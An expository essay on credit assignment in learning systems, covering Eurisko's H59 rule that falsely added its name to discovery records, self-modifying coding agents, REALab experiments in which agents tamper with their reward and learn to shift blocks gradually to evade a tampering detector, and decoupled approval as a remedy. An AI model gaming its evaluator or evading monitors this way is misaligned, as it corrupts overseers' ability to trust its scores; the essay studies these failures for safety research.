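# Credit assignment when components can influence their own evaluation

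## What credit is and how a component can affect its own

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which parts of a system deserve credit or blame for its overall result. It comes up wherever many parts act together and only their joint result is scored. If a chess program loses after forty moves, for example, the loss alone does not show which move was the mistake. In the essay *The Credit Assignment Problem*, the AI researcher Abram Demski describes four elements: a task, a strategy made of interacting pieces (rules, people, the parts of a neural network), feedback on how well the strategy is doing, and the wish to use that feedback to improve it. This is difficult because the feedback is about the whole strategy, while any adjustment must change particular pieces.

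*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment in language models, reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 writes an average of about 23,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) per problem on the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Training on such problems gives the whole answer a single verdict, correct or incorrect. GRPO, a common training method, gives every token in an answer the same credit, which is the answer's reward minus the average reward of a group of answers to the same question. This works tolerably well for short answers. But if an agent fails after a hundred turns of searching, writing and running code, an early mistake receives the same penalty as the dozens of sound steps after it.

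The word "credit" has no settled mathematical meaning. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret et al., 2023) collects half a dozen paraphrases of the problem, which agree informally that credit concerns an action's influence on an outcome, but it finds little discussion of anything more exact. For practical purposes, credit is the score that a component receives for its supposed contribution and that determines its future influence. A component can be a rule, a small network, a policy or an entire model. The contribution is "supposed" because the score may not match what the component actually contributed.

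### Some vocabulary from machine learning

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes these numbers, usually by gradient descent. The training program calculates whether slightly increasing each parameter would make the result better or worse by some chosen measure, moves each one a small step in the better direction, and repeats this many thousands of times. A frozen model's parameters stay fixed, so it can still produce answers or scores but no longer learns.

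Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A program, the agent, acts in an environment and receives numbers called rewards. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that receives a positive reward for putting a mug in the sink and a negative one for breaking it. The policy is whatever chooses the actions. In a language model, the policy is the model itself, which chooses one token after another. The goal of training is to find a policy that earns the largest total reward over time, with later rewards usually discounted.

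Rewards alone are a poor guide to distant consequences, so many systems also learn a value function, or critic, which estimates the future reward that follows from a state or an action. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this is hard because the agent observes immediate rewards, while value depends on a future it has not yet reached. A correct critic would solve the credit problem immediately because, as Demski explains, an action was good if the expected value rose after it and bad if the expected value fell.

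Where does the critic get its own training targets? It could wait for the end of each game and add up the rewards. Many methods instead update one estimate from another, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), also a textbook, gives the standard name for this, bootstrapping. The target for the present state is

target = reward + discount × estimated value of the next state.

Suppose the critic estimates the value of the present state at 5 and the next state at 8, the reward in between is 1, and the discount is 0.9. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2, so training raises the first estimate. If the next state is really worth only 4, the target should have been 4.6, and the error in the next state's estimate has moved the present state's estimate in the wrong direction.

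### The loop

Systems that assign credit use very different mechanisms but follow the same loop. A component acts, an evaluator scores it, and the score determines how much the component acts, reproduces or learns in the next round. The evaluator may be a formula, a payment rule, a value function, another model or a test. In an evolving population of rules, a rule with a high score gets copied more. In a network that sends each input to a few of its many sub-networks, a sub-network with a high score receives more inputs and therefore more training. In a language model under reinforcement learning, a high score makes similar answers more likely.

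Learning consists of this feedback from score to influence, so a designer cannot simply remove it. The feedback also makes a wrong score more harmful than a wrong entry in a table, because the overcredited component acts more often, its behaviour makes up more of the data on which the next scores depend, and it has more opportunities to affect the evaluator. Early AI researchers ran into this problem twice. A rule in Eurisko, a discovery program from around 1980, gained standing by adding its own name to the records of successful discoveries. In the "bucket brigade", a scheme in which rules passed reward back to the rules that had activated them, parasitic rules accumulated large rewards by activating useful ones.

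### Credit inflation

A system with two components, A and B, earns 10 points. Without A it earns 4, and without B it earns 9. A's real contribution is therefore 6 points and B's is 1, and an accurate evaluator would give them those amounts as credit. But B's behaviour leads the evaluator to give it a credit of 5, although its real contribution is still 1. Credit inflation is credit minus real contribution, in this case 5 − 1 = 4. If the system hands out work in proportion to credit, B's share rises from one seventh (14%) to five elevenths (45%), taking work from A, which contributes six times as much.

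This example measures credit by the difference reward, which is what the whole system earned minus what it would have earned without the component's action. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, traces it to David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), they call a component's score "factored" if the overall system benefits whenever the score rises. The difference reward is factored because the amount it subtracts (9 points in B's case) is what the system earns without B, which does not depend on what B does. Anything B does to raise its difference reward therefore raises the total by the same number of points. Inflated credit is not factored, since B's score rose by 4 points while the total stayed the same.

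A component's "real contribution" always depends on a comparison. If A and B are duplicates, and either alone would earn 8 points, then removing one changes nothing, so both have a difference reward of zero even though the pair is useful. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, averages what a component adds over all the orders in which the components could join. The first duplicate to join adds 8 and the second adds nothing, so each receives 4, and a component that never adds anything receives zero. This requires a lot of computation, because *n* components form 2ⁿ possible groups to test. Zhang therefore asks researchers to state which comparison a claim about credit uses, and a claim that credit is inflated needs to state this too.

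Random error is a different matter. Moghaddasi's benchmark is a simulated wildfire with eight firefighting agents, and the simulator can replay any moment with and without the efforts of one of them. When the two replays used different random draws for the spread of the fire, 46.9% of the measured credits came out negative, even though firefighting in this simulator can never increase the burning. With identical draws, none did. The noisy measurements are nearly useless one at a time, but they scatter around the right value, and enough repetitions average the noise away. Demski makes the same point about a family of methods called policy gradients, which credit every action that came before a reward. Bad actions sometimes gain from this, but the errors pull in different directions and should eventually cancel. Credit inflation does not cancel. An evaluator that gives B a credit of 5 because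 of how B behaves will do so in the thousandth measurement as well. (Averaging also assumes that the system does not meanwhile promote whichever component happened to get the lucky scores. Many systems do exactly that.)

Credit inflation also differs from a badly chosen goal. Dharna and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose designers reward it for minimising visible clutter, so it hides things under tables. The measurement is accurate, since the clutter is out of sight, but the designers measured the wrong thing. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish such "gaming" from tampering, in which an agent influences the process that produces its reward. One of their hypothetical agents receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and designs an update that replaces its reward function with one that always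 gives the maximum reward. A component that inflates its credit by influencing its evaluator is also tampering, but as one part of a system rather than as a whole agent.

The line between a poorly chosen goal and excess credit is not always clear. One scheme in Moghaddasi's benchmark rewards each agent for every cell it treats on or next to the fire. If two agents treat the same cell, both receive the reward, although the second adds nothing. A designer could correctly describe this both as a poorly chosen goal, accurately measured, and as credit in excess of contribution. Agents under this scheme ended with a burn score of 24.7%, compared with 20.9% for agents that received difference rewards (lower is better).

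An evaluator can also assign credit wrongly without any influence from the component. Moghaddasi tested four trained critics that predicted the team's results well, with an R² between 0.91 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect. The credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 16 times too large. At earlier moments of the fire, with more replays to reduce noise, it was 20 to 42 times too large. An error of scale alone would be harmless, because the training algorithm rescales credit. But each critic also credited some actions above others in cases where all twenty available actions led to the same result in every replay. This happened in 19 to 47 of 64 cases, depending on the critic. Agents that learned from such credit did no better than agents that all received the same team reward. An evaluator can therefore forecast a system's overall performance accurately while giving some parts too much credit,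 and checking the forecasts will not reveal the error.

### Why no intent is necessary

Selection alone can favor components that inflate their own credit, without the intent that words like "parasite" and "tampering" suggest. Suppose a system copies a hundred rules in proportion to their credit, and none of the rules represents credit or plans to obtain it. If a chance mutation gives one rule twice the credit of the others for the same work, its descendants will on average make up more than half of the population after seven rounds of copying.

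Gradient descent has the same effect by another route. Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *RecurSE*, trained a language model as a judge that checks answers against a list of criteria and writes YES or NO for each. The only reward came from a copy of the same model, which scored the judge's reasoning and received the judge's new parameters after every training step. They write the score as

S = aU + bB + ε,

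where U is the true quality of the reasoning, B is a superficial bias such as a general tendency to write YES, ε is noise, and a and b determine how strongly quality and bias affect the score. Noise averages out. Training can raise S through U, which is the purpose of the exercise, or through B, which is inflation. In one version of the set-up the copy also gave its verdicts as YES or NO. Each step that made the judge more inclined to write YES then made its own examiner more inclined to write YES, and rewards climbed while accuracy stalled. The gradient indicates which small change of parameters raises the score. It carries no label that tells quality from bias.

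Everitt and colleagues analyze agents capable enough to use such opportunities, but leave open how much understanding this takes. They cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that "competence often precedes comprehension". In a learning system, the inflation will occur even if the components never understand what they are doing.

### The paths from a component to its score

What inflation does require is a causal route. Everitt and colleagues draw decision problems as diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can gain by influencing some part of its reward process only if a chain of arrows leads from its action through that part to its reward. If the chain is missing, that kind of influence is impossible. If it is present, influence is possible but may never happen, so a diagram can clear a design of suspicion but cannot convict it. A separation between evaluator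 and evaluated is a design feature that cuts one such chain. Five kinds of path recur:

- Write access: the component can alter the record, the program or the rule that determines its score.
- Shared parameters: the component and the evaluator use some of the same weights, so that training one of them changes the other.
- Shared data or noise: both learned from the same examples or rely on the same chance events, so that the evaluator tends to err where the component errs.
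- Timing: the evaluator changes while the component changes, or pays out before the consequences are in, so that a score can rise under a shifted standard or on an unfulfilled promise.
- Information about the answer being judged: the evaluator depends on what the component shows it and has no independent knowledge, such as the correct solution, to set against it.

A single design often leaves several of these paths open. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) compares systems in which AI agents improve programs over many rounds. Each system keeps its evaluator separate, but none keeps the evaluator's source files private, and three direct their components to read those files. Adding a second judge does not necessarily close the path through shared data, because judges with common training data may have correlated biases, as *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) notes. *Keep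 or Roll Back* (2026), on robots that retrain themselves, addresses several paths at once with a "sealed" judge, whose data, parameters and schedule are hidden from the process that produces new policies. The robot's own judge also scores these policies, and the difference between the two judges' verdicts estimates how much of a reported improvement exists only inside the retraining loop.

Even a sealed evaluator must eventually release its results. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that separation must therefore cover access to outcomes as well as test data and grading rules. Once "accept" or "reject" verdicts guide later proposals, the system learns from them, and a thousand verdicts can reveal up to a thousand bits of information about a test the component has never seen.

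## Eurisko and coding agents, programs that can write to their own score

A component can influence its score most directly by writing to it. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived Eurisko, a discovery program, in 1976 and developed it at Stanford. He had a good reason to let its rules write to almost everything in the program.

Eurisko succeeded an earlier program, AM (for Automated Mathematician), which started from 115 concepts in set theory and several hundred heuristics, here meaning rules of thumb for inventing and exploring concepts, such as "look for examples" or "study the inverse of an interesting function". AM got as far as arithmetic and prime numbers, but Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that the share of good concepts among its inventions fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat concluded that heuristics written for sets were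 inadequate for numbers and that the heuristics would have to evolve along with the concepts, so the new program needed to be able to edit its own rules. Lenat's colleague Greiner (1981), in *Overview of EURISKO*, writes, "Essentially everything in EURISKO is explicit, and easy to modify." It stored its own machinery in the same form as facts about mathematics or circuit design, and the same editing functions worked on both.

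### How a heuristic earned its Worth

In *EURISKO*, Lenat (1983) calls each concept a "unit", a record of about half a page divided into named slots. Heuristics were units too. One published example comes from Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships (Eurisko's fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and 1982). The unit for the energy gun had two scores, each from 0 to 1000. Worth measured how useful energy guns were on a ship. It fell from 500 to 100 over many simulated battles, because a ship with enough armour was invulnerable to them. MyWorth measured how useful the unit was to Eurisko itself, including how little computing time it had wasted and how many of its modifications had been fruitful. It fell from 500 to 400 after comparisons with other weapons led nowhere. Another slot, MyCreator, held the name of the person who had typed in the unit or of the heuristic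 that had produced it.

Other things being equal, Eurisko ran heuristics with a higher Worth first. Lenat's paper describes these ingredients but gives no formula for passing credit from a discovery to the heuristic that made it. A log of a run on 20 March 1981, which Lenat (1981) left among his files at Stanford, shows some of the workings. Tasks on Eurisko's to-do list carried notes such as "CreditTo H7", naming the heuristic that had proposed the task. In the code of heuristic H1, the priority of a proposed task was the average of H1's own Worth and the Worth of the concept in question, so a higher Worth for H1 moved its proposals up the list. Eurisko also used credit to decide which heuristics to delete. One heuristic looked up those credited with making new units, picked out the ones whose creations had all gone unused, and deleted any of these whose Worth had fallen to 175 or below.

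The log also shows that Eurisko could alter the code that assigned credit. The name after "CreditTo" was part of the heuristic's own code, and Eurisko made new heuristics by altering a randomly chosen slot of an old one. In task 153 it altered the slot of H1 that contained this code, and the new version gave the credit to H1-2, a variant that Eurisko had made earlier. In at least five other tasks it altered the Worth slot, which held the score itself. One copy of H1 started with a Worth of 291, where the original had 705. All five changes happened to lower the score, but Eurisko could edit it like any other slot.

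### Heuristic H59

Edits of this kind happen all the time, so a rule that directs credit to itself needs to turn up only once. H59 was one of the first heuristics that Eurisko synthesized, and its Worth soon reached 999, almost the maximum. Lenat was excited, but could not tell from reading the rule why it was so good. Closer monitoring showed that whenever Eurisko made a new conjecture with a high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

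Eurisko would have made every one of those conjectures without H59, so the rule contributed nothing to them, yet its credit was close to the top of the scale. This could happen even if Eurisko judged every conjecture correctly, because the error was in the record of which rule had found each one, and the rest of the system treated that record as fact.

Lenat found this kind of manipulation "particularly difficult" to prevent. A programmer could add a check that compares each name on the list of discoverers with the rule that was running at the time, but Eurisko's rules can edit that check too. A rule that disables the check, or adds an exception for itself, regains the lost credit, and the system then promotes it over rules that left the check alone. A second check to guard the first has the same weakness. Only code that the rules cannot change avoids this problem, so Lenat finally set aside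 a small "meta-level" of protected code.

Eurisko probably lost little from this protection. Lenat had originally made the control code editable so that the program could improve it, but he reports that its attempts always resulted in bugs. How much the protection achieved depends on which code it covered, which the paper does not list. If the meta-level contained only the code that computes Worth, H59 could have continued as before by giving that code false input. To stop H59, the protected code would also have had to write the list of discoverers itself, by tracking which rule ran when.

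### How good is the evidence?

Lenat gives this famous case one paragraph, which does not include H59's code, the number of safeguards that failed before the meta-level, or how long the meta-level kept working. The phrase "this generic type of finessing" suggests that other heuristics did the same, though the paper describes none.

Johnson tells the story a second time. In this version, the rule searched the pool of new concepts for those with the highest Worth and inserted its own name in their MyCreator slots. This agrees in substance with Lenat's account and makes clear which record was corrupted, but it is not independent confirmation, since Johnson's source was Lenat. Johnson also leaves out the protected code.

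Even if no rule like H59 ever succeeded again, the meta-level might not deserve the credit. During the Traveller work, Lenat reviewed Eurisko's results after about every twelve hours of machine time, deleting heuristics that seemed invalid and rewarding those he understood and liked. He credited himself with 60% of the tournament victory. Lenat was thus a second evaluator that no rule could edit, and he caught H59 after its suspiciously high score drew attention to it.

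For forty years, nobody outside Lenat's circle could check any of this in the code. Lenat kept the program private and later said that no copy remained. In November 2023, a few months after his death, a programmer found the files in a public archive of Stanford's old computer system, where they had been password-protected during his lifetime (White_Flame, *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*). The program runs again, and seveno4, in *EURISKO*, gives instructions for starting it on a revived version of its original programming environment.

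The March 1981 log, from the same archive, confirms that rules named the recipients of credit in their own editable code, which is the weakness that H59 exploited. Neither H59 nor the protection appears in the log, but it may be too early to include them. The original heuristics in that run are numbered up to H12. Lenat added H61 to H63 for Traveller, and the published Traveller units date from June 1981. If the numbers follow the order of creation, H59 appeared in the spring of 1981, after the log, and the meta-level came later still. If a surviving copy of the source code predates H59, the absence of the protection from that copy would not count against Lenat's account. With a later copy, someone could test for the protection directly by adding a rule like H59 to the running program and seeing whether its Worth still climbs.

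### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

Language models that can write working programs have revived Eurisko's idea. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent that modifies its own code. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are infeasible, so the new system makes a change and then tests it.

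The agent consists of a frozen language model and the code around it, which gives the model tools and working procedures. Only this code evolves. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favoring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent analyzes the logs of its own evaluation, proposes a new feature and writes it into its codebase, which produces a child. The child attempts a benchmark, a fixed set of programming tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score. After 80 rounds, the best agents had raised the share of solved tasks from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of problems in existing Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

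The benchmark score plays the same role as Eurisko's Worth, since it determines how often an agent gets to reproduce. But this time the protection was there from the start, because agents cannot modify the code that maintains the archive and selects the parents. On Polyglot, agents also never see the results of the real tests while they work on a task, although the benchmark's public leaderboard lets a program see them once and try again. This keeps information about the answer from reaching an agent during a task, but some gets through between generations, because the parent reads its evaluation logs before it designs the child.

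Neither measure guarantees that the score is right. Zhang and colleagues state as a key assumption that a higher benchmark score means better coding ability, and therefore a better ability to self-modify. The fixed selection code uses the score without checking it. If a child found a way to score higher without coding better, the system would choose it as a parent more often, just as Eurisko promoted H59 because of a false record. The language models were also probably trained on the SWE-bench tasks, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, which could inflate every agent's score regardless of file permissions. The rise from 20% to 50% is harder to explain this way, because the same frozen model powered the first agent and the last. The score also more than doubled on Polyglot, which is less widely used and less likely to have been in the training data.

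Designers of self-modifying agents differ on which parts should stay fixed. Zhang and colleagues leave the modification of parent selection and archive maintenance to future work. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent also let an agent edit the procedure by which it modifies itself, and have gained performance across several domains. Like their designers, Lenat wanted this procedure to be editable in Eurisko because a fixed one limits what a system can discover. Making the procedure editable does not by itself let an agent edit its evaluator, but it does bring the agent's edits closer to the code that runs the evaluation.

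### When the evaluator is within reach

Write protection requires keeping the evaluator where the component cannot reach it, which is sometimes impossible. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, imagine a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. It could get better ratings by getting the user hooked on addictive games, since a user with simpler wishes is easier to satisfy. The evaluator here is the user's mind, which the assistant has to interact with to do its job.

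To study such cases, Kumar and colleagues built REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world in which an agent can physically disturb its own feedback. Ordinary simulators deliver the reward through a channel that the agent's actions cannot affect. REALab instead represents the reward as the distance between two blocks on the floor. A feedback program sets this distance and the agent reads it, so the agent can change the reading by pushing a block. Moving one block falsifies only the next reading, while moving the other falsifies all later ones. The experimenters score the agent separately by its true reward, which it cannot tamper with.

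Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, trained agents in this world on a task called Unlock Door. Small apples are worth 1 point each. A large apple worth 10 points lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first. An agent trained by standard reinforcement learning learned to move the blocks instead. It tampered in 78% of episodes and earned an average true reward of 1.0, while an agent with a secure reward channel earned 14.8.

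An agent can learn to evade the obvious remedy, which is to detect tampering and punish it. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on examples of tampering and honest episodes, subtracted its estimated probability of tampering from the reward, and ended the episode when that probability passed 50%. The detector caught every episode of tampering by a standard agent it had not been trained on. But an agent trained against the detector learned to move between the two blocks and shift each a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without triggering the detector. Because the penalty was part of the score, training favored tampering that the detector missed. A rule in Eurisko could also get around a safeguard, but this agent did not have to edit the detector to do so.

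### Decoupled approval

Uesato and colleagues' solution lets the agent reach the blocks but removes its incentive to move them. The first of its two parts replaces rewards with approval. At each step, a supervisor scores an action by its overall desirability, including its later consequences, and the agent learns to prefer actions with high approval. Because the agent no longer adds up future rewards, it gains nothing by preparing an opportunity to tamper later.

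The second part is the decoupling. In a given state, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out the first and asks the supervisor about the second. The answer changes only the probability of the second action.

Suppose an agent has two options, working and tampering, and chooses each half of the time. The supervisor's true approval is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to the next score that arrives. If the agent requests a score for the action it has just taken, working scores 1 and tampering scores 0 + 10 = 10, so training makes tampering more likely. If it instead requests a score for an independently drawn action, there is a 50% chance that it has just tampered, which adds 5 on average to the score for either action. Working then scores 1 + 5 = 6 and tampering 0 + 5 = 5, so the true difference of 1 remains.

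The general argument takes one line. Write *s* for the state, *k* for the action asked about, δ(*s*, *k*) for the supervisor's true approval, *c* for the amount that tampering adds, and ∇log π(*k*|*s*) for the direction in which the parameters must move to make *k* more likely. The average update is

E[(δ(*s*, *k*) + *c*) ∇log π(*k*|*s*)] = E[δ(*s*, *k*) ∇log π(*k*|*s*)] + E[*c*] · E[∇log π(*k*|*s*)].

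The last term splits into a product because *c* depends on the action taken, and *k* was drawn independently of that action. The second factor is always zero because probabilities add up to 1, so pushing every action up in proportion to how often it occurs leaves all the probabilities unchanged. This leaves the update the agent would have received without tampering. The false 10 points are still in the data, but decoupling spreads them over working and tampering alike, so they add noise that averages out instead of inflating the credit for tampering.

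Uesato and colleagues prove a similar result for Q-learning, a method that learns a value for each action and mostly takes the action with the highest value. This version needs a correction because the agent asks about some actions more often than others, and so updates their values more often. Without it, the algorithm can still learn a policy that tampers.

The proofs assume that tampering adds the same amount to the score whatever the question, but Uesato and colleagues concede that many realistic kinds of tampering do not. Suppose that tampering in the example adds its 10 points only when the question is about tampering. Working then scores 1 on average and tampering 5, so the method fails. Similarly, if the personal assistant puts a user in a good mood, the user might rate everything higher, which is harmless under decoupling. But if it persuades the user that manipulation is good for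 them, the user might rate manipulation in particular higher, which decoupling does not correct. Some tampering overwrites the score instead of adding to it. If each act of tampering replaced the next score with a 10, working would average 5.5 and tampering 5, so working would still score higher, but by half as much as before. If the overwriting were permanent, every later score would be the same and the agent could learn nothing more.

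The supervisor must also know enough to judge an action by its long-term consequences, but it does not have to recognize tampering as such. In the experiments it did not try to, and it approved actions as if the blocks could not move. The results for the Unlock Door task were as follows.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
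| Standard, with tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning, no correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row is a baseline, in which an agent with nothing to gain from the blocks still disturbed them in 6% of episodes. The decoupled policy-gradient agent disturbed them no more often. Each figure is the average of two training runs, which differed by less than 3 percentage points except for the standard agents.

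Approval accounted for most of the improvement. Among the agents based on Q-learning, approval cut tampering from 78% to 26%, and adding decoupling cut it to 12%. The agents with approval alone tampered when their route to the apples led past a block, but did not seek blocks out. In a task where every step offers a chance to tamper, approval alone would presumably help less and decoupling would matter more.

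The approval in these experiments came from a neural network that had already learned the task with secure access to the true rewards. A human supervisor would not have such a network to rely on. This is the main obstacle for coding agents, because a test suite evaluates a program by running it, while decoupled approval requires assessing a step the agent has not taken. A person or another model would have to predict whether the step is good.

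## Classifier systems, from rules that pay each other to rules scored on accuracy

The rule H59 inflated its credit by editing Eurisko's record of discoveries. Rules cannot do this in a classifier system, a kind of learning program that the computer scientist John Holland introduced in the 1970s, because they can only read and post short messages. Separate code keeps their scores and labels each message with the rule that posted it. Even so, some rules could collect far more credit than they deserved, because the payment formula responded to things other than their contribution. Researchers adjusted the formula for years before Stewart Wilson replaced its basic principle in 1995. He made a rule's reproduction depend on how accurately it predicted its earnings instead of how much it earned.

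### Messages, bids and payments

Holland and Burks, in *Method of controlling a classifier system*, a patent from the 1980s, describe the mechanism in detail. A message is a string of zeros and ones. A rule, or "classifier", consists of a condition and an action, written with the symbols 0, 1 and #. In a condition, # matches either digit, so 1#1 matches both 101 and 111. In an action, # copies a digit from the message that the rule is responding to, so the rule "if 1#1, then 0#0" answers 101 with 000. Each rule also has a strength, which is its credit. The system repeats the following cycle:

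1. An input interface translates what the system senses into messages and adds them to those that rules posted in the previous cycle.
2. The system compares every rule's condition with every message.
3. Each matching rule bids for the right to post its own message. In the basic version, the bid is a small constant × the rule's strength × its specificity, the share of its condition that consists of zeros and ones.
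4. An auction picks the winners, with some randomness so that low bidders occasionally succeed. Their messages replace the old ones, and some of these trigger actions in the outside world.
5. Each winner pays its bid to the rules whose messages it matched. If a message came from outside, that payment goes to a common treasury.
6. When the system reaches its goal, the treasury pays a reward to the rules that are active at that moment.

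The payments in step 5 are called the "bucket brigade", after the lines of people who pass buckets of water to a fire. They pass strength back from the rule that collects the reward to the earlier rules that led to it. Strength also determines which rules survive, because a genetic algorithm occasionally recombines and mutates strong rules and replaces weak rules with the offspring.

A chain of two rules shows how this is supposed to work. Rule A responds to an input by posting a message, and rule B responds to that message with an action that earns a reward of 100. *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms* (Grefenstette, 1988) gives a simplified model in which a rule pays a fixed fraction of its strength whenever it fires and receives the same fraction of any reward. In this example, the fraction is a tenth and both rules start with a strength of 50.

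In the first run, B pays 5 to A and receives 10 from the reward, so it rises to 55. A pays 5 to the treasury and receives 5 from B, so it stays at 50. In the second run, B pays 5.5 and rises to 59.5, while A pays 5, receives 5.5 and rises to 50.5. Each run closes a tenth of B's remaining distance to 100, and A follows B. At the steady state, each rule pays what it receives, which is 10 from the reward for B and 10 from B for A. Since each rule pays a tenth of its strength, both have a strength of 100.

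Grefenstette proves that this holds for a chain of any length. If every rule pays out what it takes in, neighbouring rules make equal payments, so all have equal strength. The first rule in a chain gets as much credit as the last, although no reward reaches it directly. A chain of twenty rules that takes an indirect route to the goal also ends up as strong as a chain of two that goes straight there. Wilson encountered this problem in an early system for simulated animals and later discounted each payment so that longer routes earned less.

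### Parasites

A new rule P could match the same input as A and post the same message. Holland and Burks write that suppliers share the payment, and Bull, in *Learning Classifier Systems*, specifies equal shares. A and P would therefore each receive 5 of B's payment of 10, and both would settle at a strength of 50. The system would still earn 100, but A would have lost half of its credit. With nine such copies, A's strength would fall to 10. It would then lose auctions to rules that contribute less, and the genetic algorithm might delete it.

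The equal split is defensible here because A and P are duplicates. Either could activate B alone, and the Shapley value would also give them half each. The split is harder to defend if P is less discriminating than A. Suppose two situations are equally common. In one, B's action earns 100, and both A and P post the message. In the other, it earns nothing, and only P posts the message. B now earns 50 on average, so its strength is 50 and it pays 5 each time. A receives 2.5 when it fires. P receives 2.5 in the good situation and the full 5 in the bad one, an average of 3.75. The strengths settle at 25 for A and 37.5 for P.

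P is now stronger than A because it also activates B when B is useless. Without P, the system would earn just as much in the good situation, and another rule could act in the bad one. P gains nothing directly from B's success or failure, since B pays when it uses the message, before the outcome is known. B loses strength as a result, but A bears part of that loss.

Parasites can also exploit the reward. Under the patent's payment scheme, every rule that won its bid in the successful cycle receives the reward. A rule that posts an irrelevant message whenever B is about to succeed would therefore reach B's strength of 100 while contributing nothing. According to *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (Bull, 2014), all rules that have posted a message share the reward in a 1985 paper by Holland, but not in his 1986 chapter. Rewarding only the rule that produced the final action prevents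 this kind of parasitism, but parasites earlier in the chain can continue as before.

Holland and Burks wanted to weaken unproductive rules with three taxes: one on all rules, one on rules that bid, and one on rules that win. The tax on winners targets rules that post many messages but seldom earn anything from the reward or from supplying successful rules. A parasite supplies a successful rule, so it is productive by this standard. If A and its duplicate P each pay a tax of 1 whenever they fire, both fall from 50 to 40 and their ranking does not change.

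The patent's method for calculating bids may even help parasites. A rule's bid increases with its "support", the sum of the bids behind all the messages it matches, which Holland and Burks compare to votes. P's message adds to B's support, so B is more likely to win the auction even when its action is wrong.

Holland and Burks write that after learning, a rule's strength is "a good measure of its contribution" to the program's success. This is true of the chain with only A and B. Once P joins, strength measures how often other rules use a rule's messages and how much they pay, which is not the same thing. Rules could in principle choose whom to pay, but as *The Credit Assignment Problem* explains, deciding this well is a complex task, and the rules are meant to be tiny fragments of a thought process. They need a payment formula fixed in advance, and the formula has no information about what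 would have happened without P. (The computer scientist Eric Baum later blamed the economy's treatment of money and ownership.)

### Overgeneral rules

Credit can also go wrong without any payments between rules. Suppose an overgeneral rule, G, sends the system left in two equally common states, X and Y. Going left earns 1000 in X and 0 in Y. A second rule, R, applies only in Y, where it correctly sends the system right and earns 400 every time. G is wrong half the time, but it earns 500 on average, so its strength is 500 and R's is 400. If the highest bid always wins, G beats R in Y, and the system earns nothing there instead of 400. R never fires again, and the tax on all rules gradually reduces its strength.

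If each rule wins the auction with a probability proportional to its bid, R wins some of the auctions in Y. Only R is useful there, but its wins also raise G's strength, because G fails less often and its average earnings rise. G's strength settles at about 622. G then wins 61% of the auctions in Y, where the system earns 157 on average.

Holland wanted general rules because he hoped for "default hierarchies", in which a broad rule handles the common cases and specific rules outbid it in the exceptions. The specificity factor in the bid should help R outbid G, since G's condition contains a wildcard and R's does not, but a rule also pays what it bids. Suppose G has one wildcard in six positions. Its bid is at first a sixth lower, so it keeps more of its income and grows stronger until its payments match its earnings again. If the highest bid wins, this happens at a strength of 600. G then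 bids 50, exactly what it would have bid without the specificity factor, and R still bids 40. The genetic algorithm selects rules by strength, so G's advantage there has grown, with a strength of 600 against R's 400.

An overgeneral rule also distorts the credit of the rules before it. Suppose one rule leads the system into X, another leads it into Y, and G acts next in both cases. G passes the same amount back to each, so both reach a strength of 500, although the first leads to a reward of 1000 and the second to nothing. Grefenstette compares the bucket brigade with an older scheme, the profit-sharing plan, which waits for the external reward and gives a fraction of it to every rule that fired along the way. Under this plan, the first rule's strength would approach 1000 and the second's would approach zero. But the plan also rewards any useless rules that fired, and it ignores all consequences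 after the next reward.

Kovacs, Martin and Spears (2001), in *Towards a Theory of Strong Overgeneral Classifiers*, call rules like G the "Achilles heel" of traditional systems and show that they depend on the reward function. G is dangerous only because a correct action earns a larger reward in X than in Y. If every correct action earned 1000 and every wrong one 0, G would still have a strength of 500, but R would have 1000 and would win.

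Making all rewards equal works for tasks in which each action gets its own reward. Kovacs, Lanzi and colleagues (2000) point out in *Strength or Accuracy* that in longer tasks the values of actions differ even if there is only one reward. With a discount of 0.9 per step, a correct action seven steps before a reward of 1000 is worth 478. A rule that earns 1000 at the last step and nothing at the earlier one averages 500, so it beats the correct rule at the earlier step.

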